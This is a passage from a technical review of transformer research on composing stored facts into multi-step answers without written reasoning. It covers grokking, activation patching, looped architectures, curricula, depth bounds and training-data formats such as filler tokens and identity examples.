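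The timing alone doesn't prove that clustering causes the improvement. Clustering is also not enough, because the model still has to learn the second step. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the states for composed facts clustered early, but accuracy on held-out combinations rose only gradually. Accuracy on isolated first steps followed the clustering much more closely, which makes sense because by then the model had already learned the second steps and lacked only a usable bridge entity.

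Zhang and colleagues tested the clusters more directly. They replaced the state for a bridge entity with one for the same entity from a different fact. If the two states are interchangeable, the answer should stay the same. Early in training, it usually changed. Replacements from composed facts began to preserve the answer as accuracy on held-out combinations rose. Replacements from isolated facts began to do so later, when the model also began to answer queries with an isolated first step. Replacing the state with random noise made the answers wrong, which shows that they depended on the state.

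### Whether grokking and composition go together

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found that a model can learn to compose without a long delay, and that a long delay doesn't always mean it has learned to compose. They used the same graph size but a ratio of 18, and a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had found that sharing parameters between the lower and upper layers eventually lets a model compose isolated facts, so in this transformer grokking extends to queries with two isolated facts.

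With the usual training set, the model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, the bridge entity became readable in queries made from isolated facts. But the model took until about 1 million steps to use it reliably and answer correctly.

He and colleagues then added training queries that pair each isolated fact in the test with a composed one, placing the isolated fact first in some queries and second in others. Within 300,000 training steps, the model could answer the test queries, and the bridge entity was readable whenever its answer was correct. The long delay was therefore unnecessary. However, the added queries turn the isolated facts into composed ones, so this experiment tests held-out combinations of composed facts. The result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that enough two-step queries can remove the delay.

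In a third version, the added queries used the isolated facts only as second steps. Accuracy again rose long after the model had fitted its training data, but the model's correct answers did not depend on a readable bridge entity in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". For the reasons above, an unreadable bridge entity is weak evidence by itself, so their test on new facts matters more.

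For that test, they trained the models further on 2,000 new facts about the existing objects. To limit forgetting, they included 8,000 of the old composed facts and the two-step queries those facts support. No training query used a new fact. The model that had grokked in the usual way could use a new fact as a first step almost immediately, but it failed when the new fact was needed as a second step, even though the bridge entity was readable. The model with both kinds of added query did as well as the grokked one, without the long wait. The "fake grokked" model learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

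The failure on second steps is surprising, because a model with shared layers should need only one copy of each fact. The failure suggests that the model had learned to bring particular facts into an existing procedure for composition, and that a new fact needs further training before it can serve as a second step. Because runs often exceeded 1 million training steps, He and colleagues tried only a few training sets, and it remains unclear which kinds of training data produce grokking without a readable bridge entity.

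## Longer nested queries and their cost in data and layers

The random graph experiments stop at two steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder direct answers become with three and four steps. Their larger world has 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", and the smaller has 250 people and 10 relations. The people form five equal layers. Each relation leads from a person to a random person in the layer above, and every question starts in the bottom layer, so a four-step question ends in the top layer.

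The training text contains every single-step fact, grouped into a short profile of each person ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and so on). Separate texts contain nested questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each followed immediately by its answer. The main model is a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained from scratch.

The layers of people make the task easier in one way, because each fact can be used at only one step of a question. A fact about someone in the bottom layer can only be the first step, and a fact about someone in the second layer can only be the second. The model therefore needs only one copy of each fact.

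### Ten times the data for each step

In the large world, the base training budget was 20,000 two-step questions, half of all the possible ones. The model trained on these answered 99.9% of the withheld two-step questions correctly. With the same number of three-step questions, its accuracy on withheld three-step questions was 2.5%, compared with 1% for guessing within the right layer. Accuracy rose to only 4.9% with five times as many questions, but reached 94.6% with ten times as many. Four-step questions required even more data, with accuracy at 6.3% for 50 times the base budget and 100% for 100 times.

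In the small world, where the base budget was 4,000 questions, three-step queries needed five times as much data and four-step queries needed 20 times as much.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. The trend is clear, although it rests on three query lengths and a coarse set of data budgets. The number of possible questions grows even faster, from 40,000 to 800,000 to 16 million in the large world, so the sufficient budget fell from a half to a quarter to an eighth of all possible questions.

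Some of the failures might also have disappeared with longer training. The four-step run with 50 times the base budget made at most about 80 passes over its data, while the two-step models of Wang, Yue and colleagues needed more than 1,000 passes to generalise fully.

Larger models, with up to 770 million parameters, still needed the same multiples in the small world, and so did a GPT-2 model already trained on web text in the large one. Chang and colleagues found something similar when they increased the number of objects instead of the number of steps.

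### Relation combinations or longer chains

Each additional step adds one fact to the chain but multiplies the number of possible relation sequences by 20. To separate these effects, Yao and colleagues kept the questions at four steps and restricted which relations could appear in the first two. With only one relation allowed at each of those steps, the base data budget was enough for 80% accuracy, but the amount of data needed rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They therefore attribute the growing need for data to the number of relation combinations rather than the number of facts in a chain.

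This is good evidence that a chain isn't hard to learn just because it is long. But if the first two relations are always "instructor" and "teacher", the model can learn a single merged table for the pair, with only 100 entries, which effectively shortens the question. The restricted world also has 40,000 possible questions, the same number as the two-step task. So the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn four separate lookups from the base budget.

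### What the test questions withheld

In the large world, the bottom layer has 100 people, so the two-step task has 100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 questions. Their second steps use the 100 × 20 = 2,000 facts about people in the second layer, so each of these facts belongs to 20 questions on average. A test question can therefore be new even if its second-step fact also appears in other questions.

Training used a random half of the questions. If a fact belongs to exactly 20 questions, the chance that all of them were withheld is about 1 in 2²⁰, or one in a million. Some people in the second layer have fewer relations leading to them, which raises the average chance to a few in 100,000. The expected number of facts missing from the second steps in training, out of 2,000, is still below 0.1. Facts are even less likely to be missing from the first steps, because each one belongs to exactly 20 questions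 there.

The relation sequences aren't new either. There are 400 ordered pairs of relations, and each appears in about 50 training questions. In the training sets that were large enough for longer questions, each three-step sequence appeared about 25 times and each four-step sequence about 12 times.

Success on this test therefore shows that a model can join facts into a new chain if it has trained on each fact in the same position. This is real composition, because merged tables help no more here than in the random graph. The test does not cover isolated facts, new sequences of relations, or questions longer than those in training.

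### One lookup after another

The starting object comes near the end of these questions, unlike in the random graph texts, so the model can't start the lookups until that object appears. Yao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the result of each step from the internal states of a successful four-step model. Only the last position before the answer reliably contained all four results.

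Being able to read the bridge entity from the model's activations is only weak evidence that the model uses it, so they also used activation patching. They replaced the state at the last position with the state from another question, chosen so that only one intermediate result differed.

In the four-object world, the query g(f(a)) goes through b to c, and f(f(b)) goes through d to c. If a researcher copies the state from the second query into the first while it still represents the bridge entity d, the model will apply g to d and answer b instead of c. If the researcher copies it after the second lookup, both states represent c, so the answer stays the same. Patching therefore does damage only in the layers where the model represents the bridge entity but has not yet used it.

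In the trained model, changing the first result did the most damage in the first layer, and changing the second did the most in layers two and three. The third and fourth results mattered in later layers. This is strong evidence that the model looks up one person after another in successive layers.

If so, longer questions should need deeper models. A preliminary test in the small world supports this. It used the amounts of data that had been enough for 12-layer models.

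| Steps | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Each further step took about one more layer to reach 90%. Shallower models might have done better with more data, so the table doesn't establish the minimum depth.

### A lower bound on depth

Yao and colleagues also proved that depth has to grow with the number of steps under certain conditions. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns a transformer with L layers and H attention heads per layer, whose internal states consist of d numbers with p bits each. If it answers all k-step questions correctly, then for some sets of relations

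L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The theorem assumes that each position can use only earlier ones, that the relations come before the person's name, and that the world has at least k + 2 entities. The most restrictive assumption is that the attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about.

In the proof, Alice knows the relations and Bob knows the person. Alice can compute everything that happens before the name. Bob has to process the last four positions, and he needs from Alice only what the attention heads bring there from earlier positions, which is 4HL vectors of pd bits each. Because attention doesn't depend on the person, Alice can send the same message whichever person Bob has. Her 4HLpd bits must therefore be enough to identify the complete function that the k relations produce together.

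The last step is to find relations that produce many different functions. One relation can move every entity but one around a circle. A second relation can send one particular entity on the circle to the entity outside it and leave every other entity in place. Sequences of k relations that never use this second relation twice in a row produce at least 1.5ᵏ different functions. Telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH must be at least k/2, which gives the bound.

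The bound is far too weak to explain the table above. With 768 numbers per state, 12 heads and 16 bits of precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the theorem does not rule out a single layer for any question of up to 1.2 million steps. The theorem describes what happens as the questions and the world grow without limit while the model's width stays fixed.

The assumption about attention also matters. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes a task in which the model follows a chain of k pointers in the prompt. About log₂k + 2 layers are enough, because attention can follow the pointers and merge neighbouring steps, as in the tasks of Liu, Ash and colleagues. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a lower bound without restricting attention, but for a harder task whose functions each take an additional argument. According to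 Yao and colleagues, it is still unknown whether such a bound holds for ordinary nested questions.

Ramesh and colleagues showed that a single layer is enough when the model writes out its steps. For answers without written steps, the constructions in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) need either embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) whose size grows as Rᵏ for R relations, or a feed-forward part whose width is about equal to the number of facts.

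### Whether learning the parts makes the whole cheaper

So far the composed training questions all had the same length as the test questions. It seems natural to add easier material, but an earlier study found little benefit from this. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, considered a model with enough examples to learn every part of a composed task, and set out four hypotheses about how many examples of the whole task it would then need:

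- a small, constant number
- fewer than its hardest part requires
- fewer than all the parts require together
- more than all the parts require together

They tested the last three by training LLaMA-type models on four tasks. In one, each word in a chain starts with the two characters that ended the previous word, and the model has to output the right-hand neighbour of every word in the chain. Another asks for such a chain in reverse order, with a number calculated for each word. The other two are multiplication and finding the highest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list.

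The fourth hypothesis fitted all four tasks. The neighbour task needed about a million examples, roughly ten times as many as all its parts combined. Leaving the parts out of training made little difference, so the model apparently didn't reuse what it had learned from them.

The neighbour task probably needs so many examples because it requires direct composition. To find the next output, the model has to go left from the neighbour it has just written, find the matching word, and go right again, all without writing the intermediate words. The model learned from far fewer examples on a subtask that was identical except that the matching words were written out. Training signals for the intermediate words also helped. With these signals at its middle layers, a model of 28 million parameters learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the ordinary model, with 150 million parameters, scored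 zero with the same number.

Thomm and colleagues tested the first hypothesis by giving GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro a few examples in the prompt. Neither solved the neighbour task, even with a description and worked steps. OpenAI's then-new o1-preview reached 70% with a description and written reasoning, so even in 2024 not every model failed.

### Easier questions first

Yao and colleagues compared two ways of adding shorter questions to the training data. In mixed training, the model gets questions of all lengths from the start. In a curriculum, it starts with two-step questions, then gets three-step questions as well, and finally four-step ones. Both versions used the same additional questions and the same number of training steps. The researchers removed test questions that contained one of the shorter training questions. The table shows how many questions of the target length the model needed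 to reach at least 80% accuracy, as a multiple of the base budget.

| World and target | Target length only | Mixed | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, three steps | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Small, four steps | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Large, three steps | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Large, four steps | 100 | 100 | 5 |

The table somewhat overstates the curriculum's benefit because it leaves out the easier questions. For four steps in the large world, the model needed 32,000 two-step, 100,000 three-step and 100,000 four-step questions. That total of 232,000 is almost nine times fewer than the 2 million needed without the curriculum, while counting only the four-step questions gives a factor of 20. For three steps, the reduction was slightly under threefold. Even with the curriculum, the number of questions needed grew with query length.

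Activation patching suggests why the order matters. In the model trained only on four-step questions, the lookups for the first three bridge entities appeared at about the same time, after roughly 17,000 training steps. With a curriculum, they appeared one after another, each building on the earlier ones.

### What theory says about the order

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that easier examples can make an otherwise infeasible task learnable. Their task alternates between k hidden functions, which the model has to learn, and k functions that the prompt supplies. All are one-to-one on N objects. A question might combine the fact in the prompt that John plays quarterback with the learned fact that a quarterback plays football.

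A transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can represent the solution. Its first layer applies one hidden function and one supplied function, and the later layers combine neighbouring stretches of the composition.

Learning this solution from complete k-fold examples is much harder. The proof covers methods that learn only from approximate averages over the data, a standard model of gradient descent. Such a method needs either a number of averages that grows exponentially with k or averages so precise that, by the usual estimate, they require exponentially many examples. Learning is hard because a partly correct solution agrees with the right answers hardly more often than chance, so training gets almost no sign of progress, even though about kN log N examples contain enough information to determine the hidden functions.

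A curriculum of query lengths 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k needs at most on the order of k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each stage trains one more layer. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove the same guarantee for training on a mixture of all these lengths. The model still learns the lengths in order, because a higher layer gets no useful training signal until the layer below has learned its part.

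In a small experiment with five objects, a standard transformer learned four-fold compositions from 100,000 examples of lengths one, two and four, but failed when all its examples were four-fold. The result on mixtures seems to conflict with results from the large world, where mixing lengths hardly helped. But the proof is for a simplified transformer without feed-forward parts, in which the researchers fixed some parameters to match the known solution. An ordinary model has to find the whole solution itself, and may not do so in the available training time.

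Other theoretical work also supports using curricula. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) considers a sequence of tasks, each moderately harder than the last, and shows that the saving can grow exponentially with the number of tasks. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes an algorithm that creates its own curriculum by splitting long problems into shorter ones and using earlier models' failures to choose which to train on.

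### When the cost stops growing

The exponential growth can be avoided. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models that apply the same layers repeatedly, in a world of 200 objects and 10 relations. They used the same number of questions, 15,000, for each length and added the next length once the model reached 95% on the current one. Learning to answer four-step questions took more than 1.3 million training steps. After that, each additional length, up to 22-step questions, took roughly 8,000 training steps or fewer.

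Two differences from the layered worlds probably account for much of this. A model that reuses its layers doesn't have to learn a separate lookup for each step. The facts also aren't tied to one step, so practice with a fact in one step can help in another, whereas in the layered worlds the first and fourth steps use entirely different facts.

Curricula also seem to matter less when models write out their steps. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) further trained pretrained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic puzzles, with the same amount of training in every condition. Neither an easy-to-hard order nor the reverse was consistently better than a random one. For example, when they trained Llama 3.2-1B by reinforcement learning on problems with one to five inference steps, its accuracy on problems with 11 or more steps rose from 3% to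 27% with a random order and to 28% with a curriculum.

These models could already solve many of the easiest problems before the additional training, so a curriculum had less to add. Writing out intermediate results may also remove much of the difficulty that a curriculum addresses. When Chang and colleagues trained models to do this, the amount of data the models needed grew with the number of objects at nearly the same rate for two, three and five steps.

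## Training changes that extend composition to facts learned in isolation

In the random graph experiments, models could recall an isolated fact but could not use it as the second step of a query. For example, if g(b) = c is an isolated fact, the model completes "a f" with b and "b g" with c, but gets "a f g" wrong. Researchers have since found several changes to training that let a model answer such queries, some of which also help explain the failure.

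### What a single fact teaches the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues traced both kinds of text through an ordinary eight-layer transformer. In "a f g", the bridge entity b was readable at the position of f by layer 5. The answer c began to appear at the position of g at layer 6, so the upper layers did the second lookup, as in the model of Wang, Yue and colleagues.

The model processes a single fact such as "b g c" differently. Both b and g are in the text from the start, so the lower layers can find c, and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. Training on this fact never makes the upper layers combine b with g. The two-step queries in training do make the upper layers combine facts in this way, but those queries don't include the isolated facts.

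One test of this account measures how much the upper layers compute. Zhang and colleagues fitted a single matrix to predict the final layer's internal state at the function's position from an earlier layer's state at the same position. If the upper layers only pass an answer along, one matrix should be enough for all facts. For single facts, the prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect, even on examples not used to fit the matrix. For two-step queries, it was clearly worse, though predictions from later layers were better. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because at layer 5 of a two-step query the last position may hold g but not yet b, and then no calculation on that state alone could give the answer.

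In a second test, the researchers blocked attention from g to b in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, this did great damage in the lower layers and very little in layers 6 to 8. In two-step queries, blocking attention from the second function to the first had little effect in the lower layers but cut accuracy to almost zero in layers 6 to 8. Together with the earlier patching test, in which the upper layers came to work with a bridge entity's state taken from a different fact, this is good evidence that the missing step is the second lookup.

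Kohli and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their ordinary model, a bridge entity from an isolated fact became readable only in layer 7 or later, perhaps too late for another lookup. This delay may contribute to failures when both facts are isolated, but it can't explain why models also fail when the first fact is a composed one, whose bridge entity becomes readable early enough.

### Training the upper layers on internal states

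The most direct remedy is to give the upper layers the practice they lack. Zhang and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They trained the model normally for 3.5 million steps, until it could handle isolated facts as first steps.
2. They collected the layer-5 state of each object when it served as a bridge entity, and of each function when it came second.
3. For each isolated fact, such as g(b) = c, they fed the states for b and g straight into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output c.
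4. They alternated this with normal training, so that the model kept its existing abilities.

Accuracy rose substantially on queries with isolated second steps, although the model never trained on a two-step query that used an isolated fact. The additional phase took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training.

This is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because ordinary training alone had never produced the improvement. It is less attractive as a general remedy, because researchers have to write the missing second copy of each fact into the upper layers by hand and know where in the model the second step begins.

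### Using the same layers twice

Looping removes the need to store a second copy of each fact. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes its internal states through the same layers several times. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their model the same parameters as the bottom four. The first pass finds b, and the second can use the same stored fact g(b) = c that the model learned from "b g c". This works only if the state that represents b after the first pass resembles the token b.

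Sharing parameters pushed the bridge entity's state in layer 5 towards the state of the entity's own token in layer 1. The cosine similarity between the two states was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the ordinary one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same effect without sharing parameters. They fed the embeddings of tokens such as b and g directly into layer 5, so that the upper half also learned every fact. One version added this to normal training, while another removed single facts from normal training and taught them to each half separately. The table shows accuracy on the three query types that involve isolated facts.

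| Training | Composed, then isolated | Isolated, then composed | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost 0% | Over 80% | Almost 0% |
| Upper half also learns single facts | Nearly 100% | 6% | 4% |
| Each half learns single facts separately | High | 25% | 15% |
| Looped | 97% | 97% | 84% |

The second row shows that storing the facts in the upper half is not enough. This let the model use an isolated fact as a second step, but the model mostly lost the ability to use one as a first step, probably because the bridge entity no longer reached the upper half in a form it could use. Looping deals with both problems. Its advantage may be smaller than the table suggests, because elsewhere in the paper the looped model's figures for the last two columns are 80% and 60%.

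The result also varied with the model and the data. A looped four-layer model reached only about 10% on pairs of isolated facts, and deeper looped models did better. An eight-layer Llama-style model reached 54%. On facts about people from Wikidata, written in natural language, the two designs scored 66% and 62%. The researchers had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata because real collections of facts tend to offer far fewer two-step combinations per fact than these models need.

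Kohli and colleagues found the same benefit with a block of four layers in a world of the same size. With one round, the model failed on pairs of isolated facts no matter how long it trained. It learned them after about 7,000 passes over the data with two rounds, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as two rounds, still failed.

### More rounds for longer queries

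A looped model can also run for more rounds at test time than in training. Kohli and colleagues trained several models on queries of up to 12 steps. All of them did poorly on longer queries until the researchers increased the number of rounds. With more rounds, a model trained with six could answer queries of up to 14 steps, and one trained with eight could answer up to 19. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers didn't extrapolate at all.

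Too many rounds are harmful, a problem known as overthinking. For queries of every length, the model's preference for the right answer over the strongest alternative grew for a while and then shrank. Models trained with a varying number of rounds lost this preference more slowly. Kohli and colleagues also let the model stop once its output had almost stopped changing and it was fairly certain of its answer. With the first condition alone, the model often stopped too early.

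Extrapolation depended on the model's starting values. In the main experiments, these values were set so that each round initially left its input unchanged. With the usual random values instead, five runs of the same model ranged from no extrapolation to some, and three of them got worse with additional rounds.

In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on up to 40 steps did well on 80, a seemingly far more impressive result. Kohli and colleagues were suspicious, so they used activation patching on a 60-step query and found that only the last few functions had much effect on the answer.

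The cause was that the world's functions could send several objects to the same output. Once two chains reach the same object, they stay together as long as the same functions follow, so after many steps the last few functions alone are often enough to predict the answer. The researchers therefore rebuilt the world with one-to-one functions, and the figures of 14 and 19 steps come from this version. They tested queries longer than those in training only with composed facts, so it remains unclear whether a looped model can use isolated facts in such queries.

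### Where looping falls short

Looping worked in worlds with few isolated facts and many two-step queries. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, with two separate graphs that each had 500 objects and used the same 50 functions. The training data contained all 5,000 single-step facts of each graph, but two-step queries about only one graph. Half of all facts were therefore isolated, compared with 5% in the earlier world, and there were two training queries per composed fact instead of 7.2.

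A looped model with two rounds answered 71.1% of new queries correctly on the first graph and 8.3% on the second. After the first round, it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both graphs, so a failure to find that entity doesn't explain the difference. But the internal state pointed in a rather different direction from the bridge entity's embedding, with a cosine similarity of 0.27 in the second graph.

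Fu and colleagues then changed only this state in the trained model. They decoded the most probable object from it and mixed that object's embedding into the state before the second round. Accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with 10% of the embedding in the mixture, and to nearly 100% with about 50%. The model had therefore stored the second fact where it could retrieve it and lacked only a usable input. Researchers could decode the bridge entity from the original state, but the model couldn't use it in that form.

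DiscoLoop builds this correction into the architecture by adding the embedding of the predicted token to every state between rounds. It was almost perfect in Fu and colleagues' tests, but at most 1.2% accurate on isolated facts when Zhang and Chen wrote the same world as short sentences. They suspect that the design lets the model copy an answer from the first round, so single facts no longer train the lookup that the second round needs. Baton, their modified transformer mentioned earlier, puts the bridge entity's embedding in a separate slot. In its successful versions, the position that gives the answer cannot read an answer copied from the first round.

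Baton could still recall both facts despite its decline under training on every token, so forgetting did not cause the decline. Changing the training targets raised its average peak accuracy on isolated facts from 78% to 93% but did not stop the decline. A looped architecture therefore makes composition with isolated facts possible, but a model can fail to learn it or later lose it.

### Presenting facts in second-step position

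Venuto and Venuto kept the ordinary eight-layer transformer and changed only the training text. They presented each single-step fact in a second format as well, with a meaningless filler token in front (shown here as an underscore):

```
two-step query:     a f g c
ordinary fact:        b g c
additional format:  _ b g c
```

A GPT-2-style model has a separate vector for each position in the text. In the ordinary format, g is the second token, but in a two-step query it is the third. The filler moves g and the answer c to their query positions. It also puts b in the position of f, where the model forms the bridge entity during a query.

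The main world had 200 objects, each with a value for all 20 functions, making 4,000 facts. Of these, 5% were isolated. Training included 12.6 two-step queries per composed fact, or about two thirds of all those possible. With the additional format, the model eventually answered queries with two isolated facts perfectly.

Three ablations, in which the researchers removed one ingredient at a time, show what the result depends on:

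- **The new format for composed facts.** When only isolated facts appeared with the filler, the model failed on queries that combined them. Having a fact in the right position is therefore not enough.
- **The new format for some isolated facts.** Accuracy on isolated facts was only partial.
- **All two-step queries.** The model then failed on composed and isolated facts alike, so the new format does not teach composition by itself.

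Venuto and Venuto suggest that composed facts link the two formats. Because these facts appear both in two-step queries and in the new format, the model can learn one procedure for both and then apply it to isolated facts. Without this link, it may treat the filler as the sign of an unrelated task. This is plausible, but they didn't check it by examining the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis doesn't fully explain the result, because the lower layers could still find the answer to "_ b g" and leave nothing for the upper layers to compute.

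The evidence is less complete for the original world of 2,000 objects and 200 functions. Accuracy on isolated facts rose much later there and had not reached 100% when training ended. Giving the new format to only some of the isolated facts produced no success, although longer training might have changed that.

### The dispute over the identity bridge

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) made an even simpler change to the data. For each bridge entity b, they added a training example with b as both the input and the output. They reasoned that the usual data contains nothing to indicate that b as an answer and b as an input are the same object.

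An activation patching test supported this. Lin and colleagues took a model's state for "a f" and inserted it in place of b in "b g". A model trained without the identity examples couldn't produce c from it.

The training data contained single-step facts and identity examples but no two-step queries. The second step always used the same function, while the number of possible first functions varied from one to nine. With a single first function, accuracy on two-step queries was close to 100%. It fell steadily as the number of first functions grew, in GPT-2 and in three more modern designs.

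The researchers themselves don't think that the models learned two-step inference. They analysed a much simpler model that only adds up scores. Its score for the answer c is

S(c) = W(a, c) + W(f, c) + W(g, c),

where each W is a learned number that says how strongly one token favours c. A sum ignores the order of the functions, and nothing in it represents f(a), so this model cannot do one lookup after another. It can still get the right answer if a favours c directly.

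The identity examples create such a preference. The fact "a f b" makes the model more likely to output b when the input contains a, and the identity example does the same when the input contains b. The fact "b g c" makes c more likely when the input contains b. Training tends towards solutions in which tokens share structure, so a comes to resemble b and also makes c more likely. The functions then only determine whether the answer is a bridge entity or a final object. Lin and colleagues proved that, with one first function, the solution training tends towards answers every two-step query correctly with identity examples and none without them. The proof assumes many objects and a technical condition on the solution.

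GPT-2's accuracy fell along with this simple model's, and their scores had a similar structure. GPT-2 therefore likely uses the same shortcut, though this doesn't prove it. Lin and colleagues also saw signs of the shortcut in pretrained models. After fine-tuning the models on single-step facts, they gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as one asking where a novel was born. The probability of the author's birthplace rose most for questions the models had learned to answer correctly.

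Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, describe a similar mechanism more favourably, as a form of analogy. If a and b have similar internal representations, what the model has learned about b carries over to a. They proved that this transfer requires identity examples in a simplified one-layer model. In their GPT-2 experiments, accuracy was 99.7% with identity examples and 0% without them.

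However, their test prompt is "a g", with g(f(a)) as the expected answer. Because the prompt omits f, it tests the direct link from a to c rather than two-step inference. In their world, a has no value of its own for g, so the link causes no errors. In the four-object world, g(a) is a, so answering c would be wrong, like answering a question about where Ana works with her mother's employer. The claim that identity examples are necessary also doesn't hold beyond the simplified setting, since looped models combined isolated facts without them.

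Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples in their denser world, again without two-step queries in training. The model fitted its training data almost perfectly but got every two-step query wrong, including those made from composed facts. They describe the experiment as an adaptation, because their world has 20 functions that can appear in either step. The shortcut account predicts this failure. Each object starts 20 × 20 = 400 two-step queries with answers spread over 200 objects, so a fixed preference for one answer is almost useless. They didn't test whether identity examples help when training also includes two-step queries.

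Under some training settings, identity examples may teach a model more than a shortcut. With several first functions, Lin and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by using smaller initial parameter values or stronger weight decay. The states for "a f" then moved closer to those for b, as two-step inference would require. But this evidence comes from a two-dimensional picture of a few examples, and no patching test shows that these models look up b and then c.

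### Architecture, data and the format of the test

Looping can be enough to make isolated facts usable without changing the data, and the filler format can do the same without changing the architecture, so neither the data nor the architecture alone explains the failure. An ordinary transformer has room for a second copy of the isolated facts, but ordinary training doesn't reward storing one. Looping makes that copy unnecessary, while the filler format seems to reward the model for treating isolated facts like composed ones.

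Whether looping works still depends on the data, as the low scores in the two-graph world show. The model in He et al. also shared its layers, but it could not use newly added facts as second steps.

Whether success counts as generalisation depends partly on what the researchers had to do for each fact. The filler format requires some generalisation, because the model has to apply a rule it practised only on other facts. But the format also shows the model each isolated fact in the position where the test will need it. The partial result in the second ablation suggests that the model cannot use facts that lack this preparation. A three-step query would presumably need another version of each fact, with two fillers.

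The identity bridge has the same limitation. When Lin and colleagues kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept. Training the upper layers on internal states also requires going through the isolated facts one by one. Looping doesn't require this step, so its successes are stronger evidence that a model has learned to compose in general.

A stricter test of the filler format would wait until the model had learned to compose, teach it some new facts in the ordinary format only, and then query those facts as second steps. Another would reword the query so that the second function was no longer in a fixed position. In natural text, the same fact appears in many positions, which might give a model some of this practice without a special format, but none of these experiments tests that.

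## Facts about invented people, and two-step questions to pretrained models

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues tested whether models combine facts more easily when the facts appear in ordinary prose. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, plus one friend and one enemy among the other people. Every biography comes in five wordings, with the facts in a different order each time.

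"Where was Ana's friend born?" is a two-step query in this world, with the friend as the bridge entity. The first step can be either of two relations (friend or enemy) and the second can be any of eight, so each person has eight single-step facts and 16 two-step questions.

### Two populations that never meet

The researchers divided the people into two populations of 50,000. The training text could include composed statements as well as biographies for the exposed population, but it contained only biographies for the unexposed population. Friends and enemies always came from the same population. Otherwise, a statement about where an exposed person's friend was born might reveal an unexposed person's birth city outside the biographies.

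A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters was trained from scratch, then fine-tuned on questions about three quarters of the exposed people. It was then tested on questions about the remaining quarter and the unexposed population.

With biographies alone, the model correctly answered 97% of single-step questions about unexposed people but only 1% of two-step questions. Adding two-step questions to the fine-tuning raised accuracy on them to 8% for exposed people and left it at 1% for unexposed people. Models with up to 774 million parameters did no better on unexposed people.

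The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text about exposed people. A sentence could leave out the bridge entity ("Ana's friend was born in Porto") or name it ("Ana's friend Ben was born in Porto"). The same information could also appear as a triple, such as "Ana, friend.birthcity, Porto". The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Added text | Exposed, two steps | Unexposed, one step | Unexposed, two steps |
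|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Sentences without the bridge | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Sentences with the bridge | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Triples without the bridge | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Triples with the bridge | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| Both kinds of triple | 69% | 48% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 79% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence and triple | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| Everything above | 71% | 80% | 1% |

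Some formats displaced the biographies, and the model then forgot many single facts about unexposed people. The formats that preserved those facts also failed, so forgetting doesn't explain the results in the last column. In a repeat with a Llama-style model, triples without the bridge left single-step accuracy at 99% for unexposed people, but two-step accuracy was still 1%.

Naming the bridge entity did not help by itself, probably because it turns the statement into a single-step fact. After "Ana's friend Ben was born in", the model can predict "Porto" from Ben's name alone. It has to get from Ana to Porto only when the statement leaves out Ben's name.

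### Whether the exposed people show composition

The 76% is weak evidence of composition, because the composed statements in the training data give the answer without naming the bridge entity. The researchers withheld the test questions from fine-tuning, but they drew the composed statements from the whole exposed population, so the model had probably trained on "Ana's friend was born in Porto" before it had to say where Ana's friend was born. It could have stored the friend's birth city as one more fact about Ana.

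Two other figures support this reading. In the best format, the model named the right friend or enemy only 60% of the time but answered 76% of two-step questions correctly. A model that looks up the friend first should rarely do better on two steps than on that lookup. When the model answered both single-step questions correctly, its two-step accuracy was only 60%, although knowing both parts should help a model that composes them. However, the paper also gives 99% as the average over all single-step questions in this condition, which is impossible if two of the eight kinds are at 60%.

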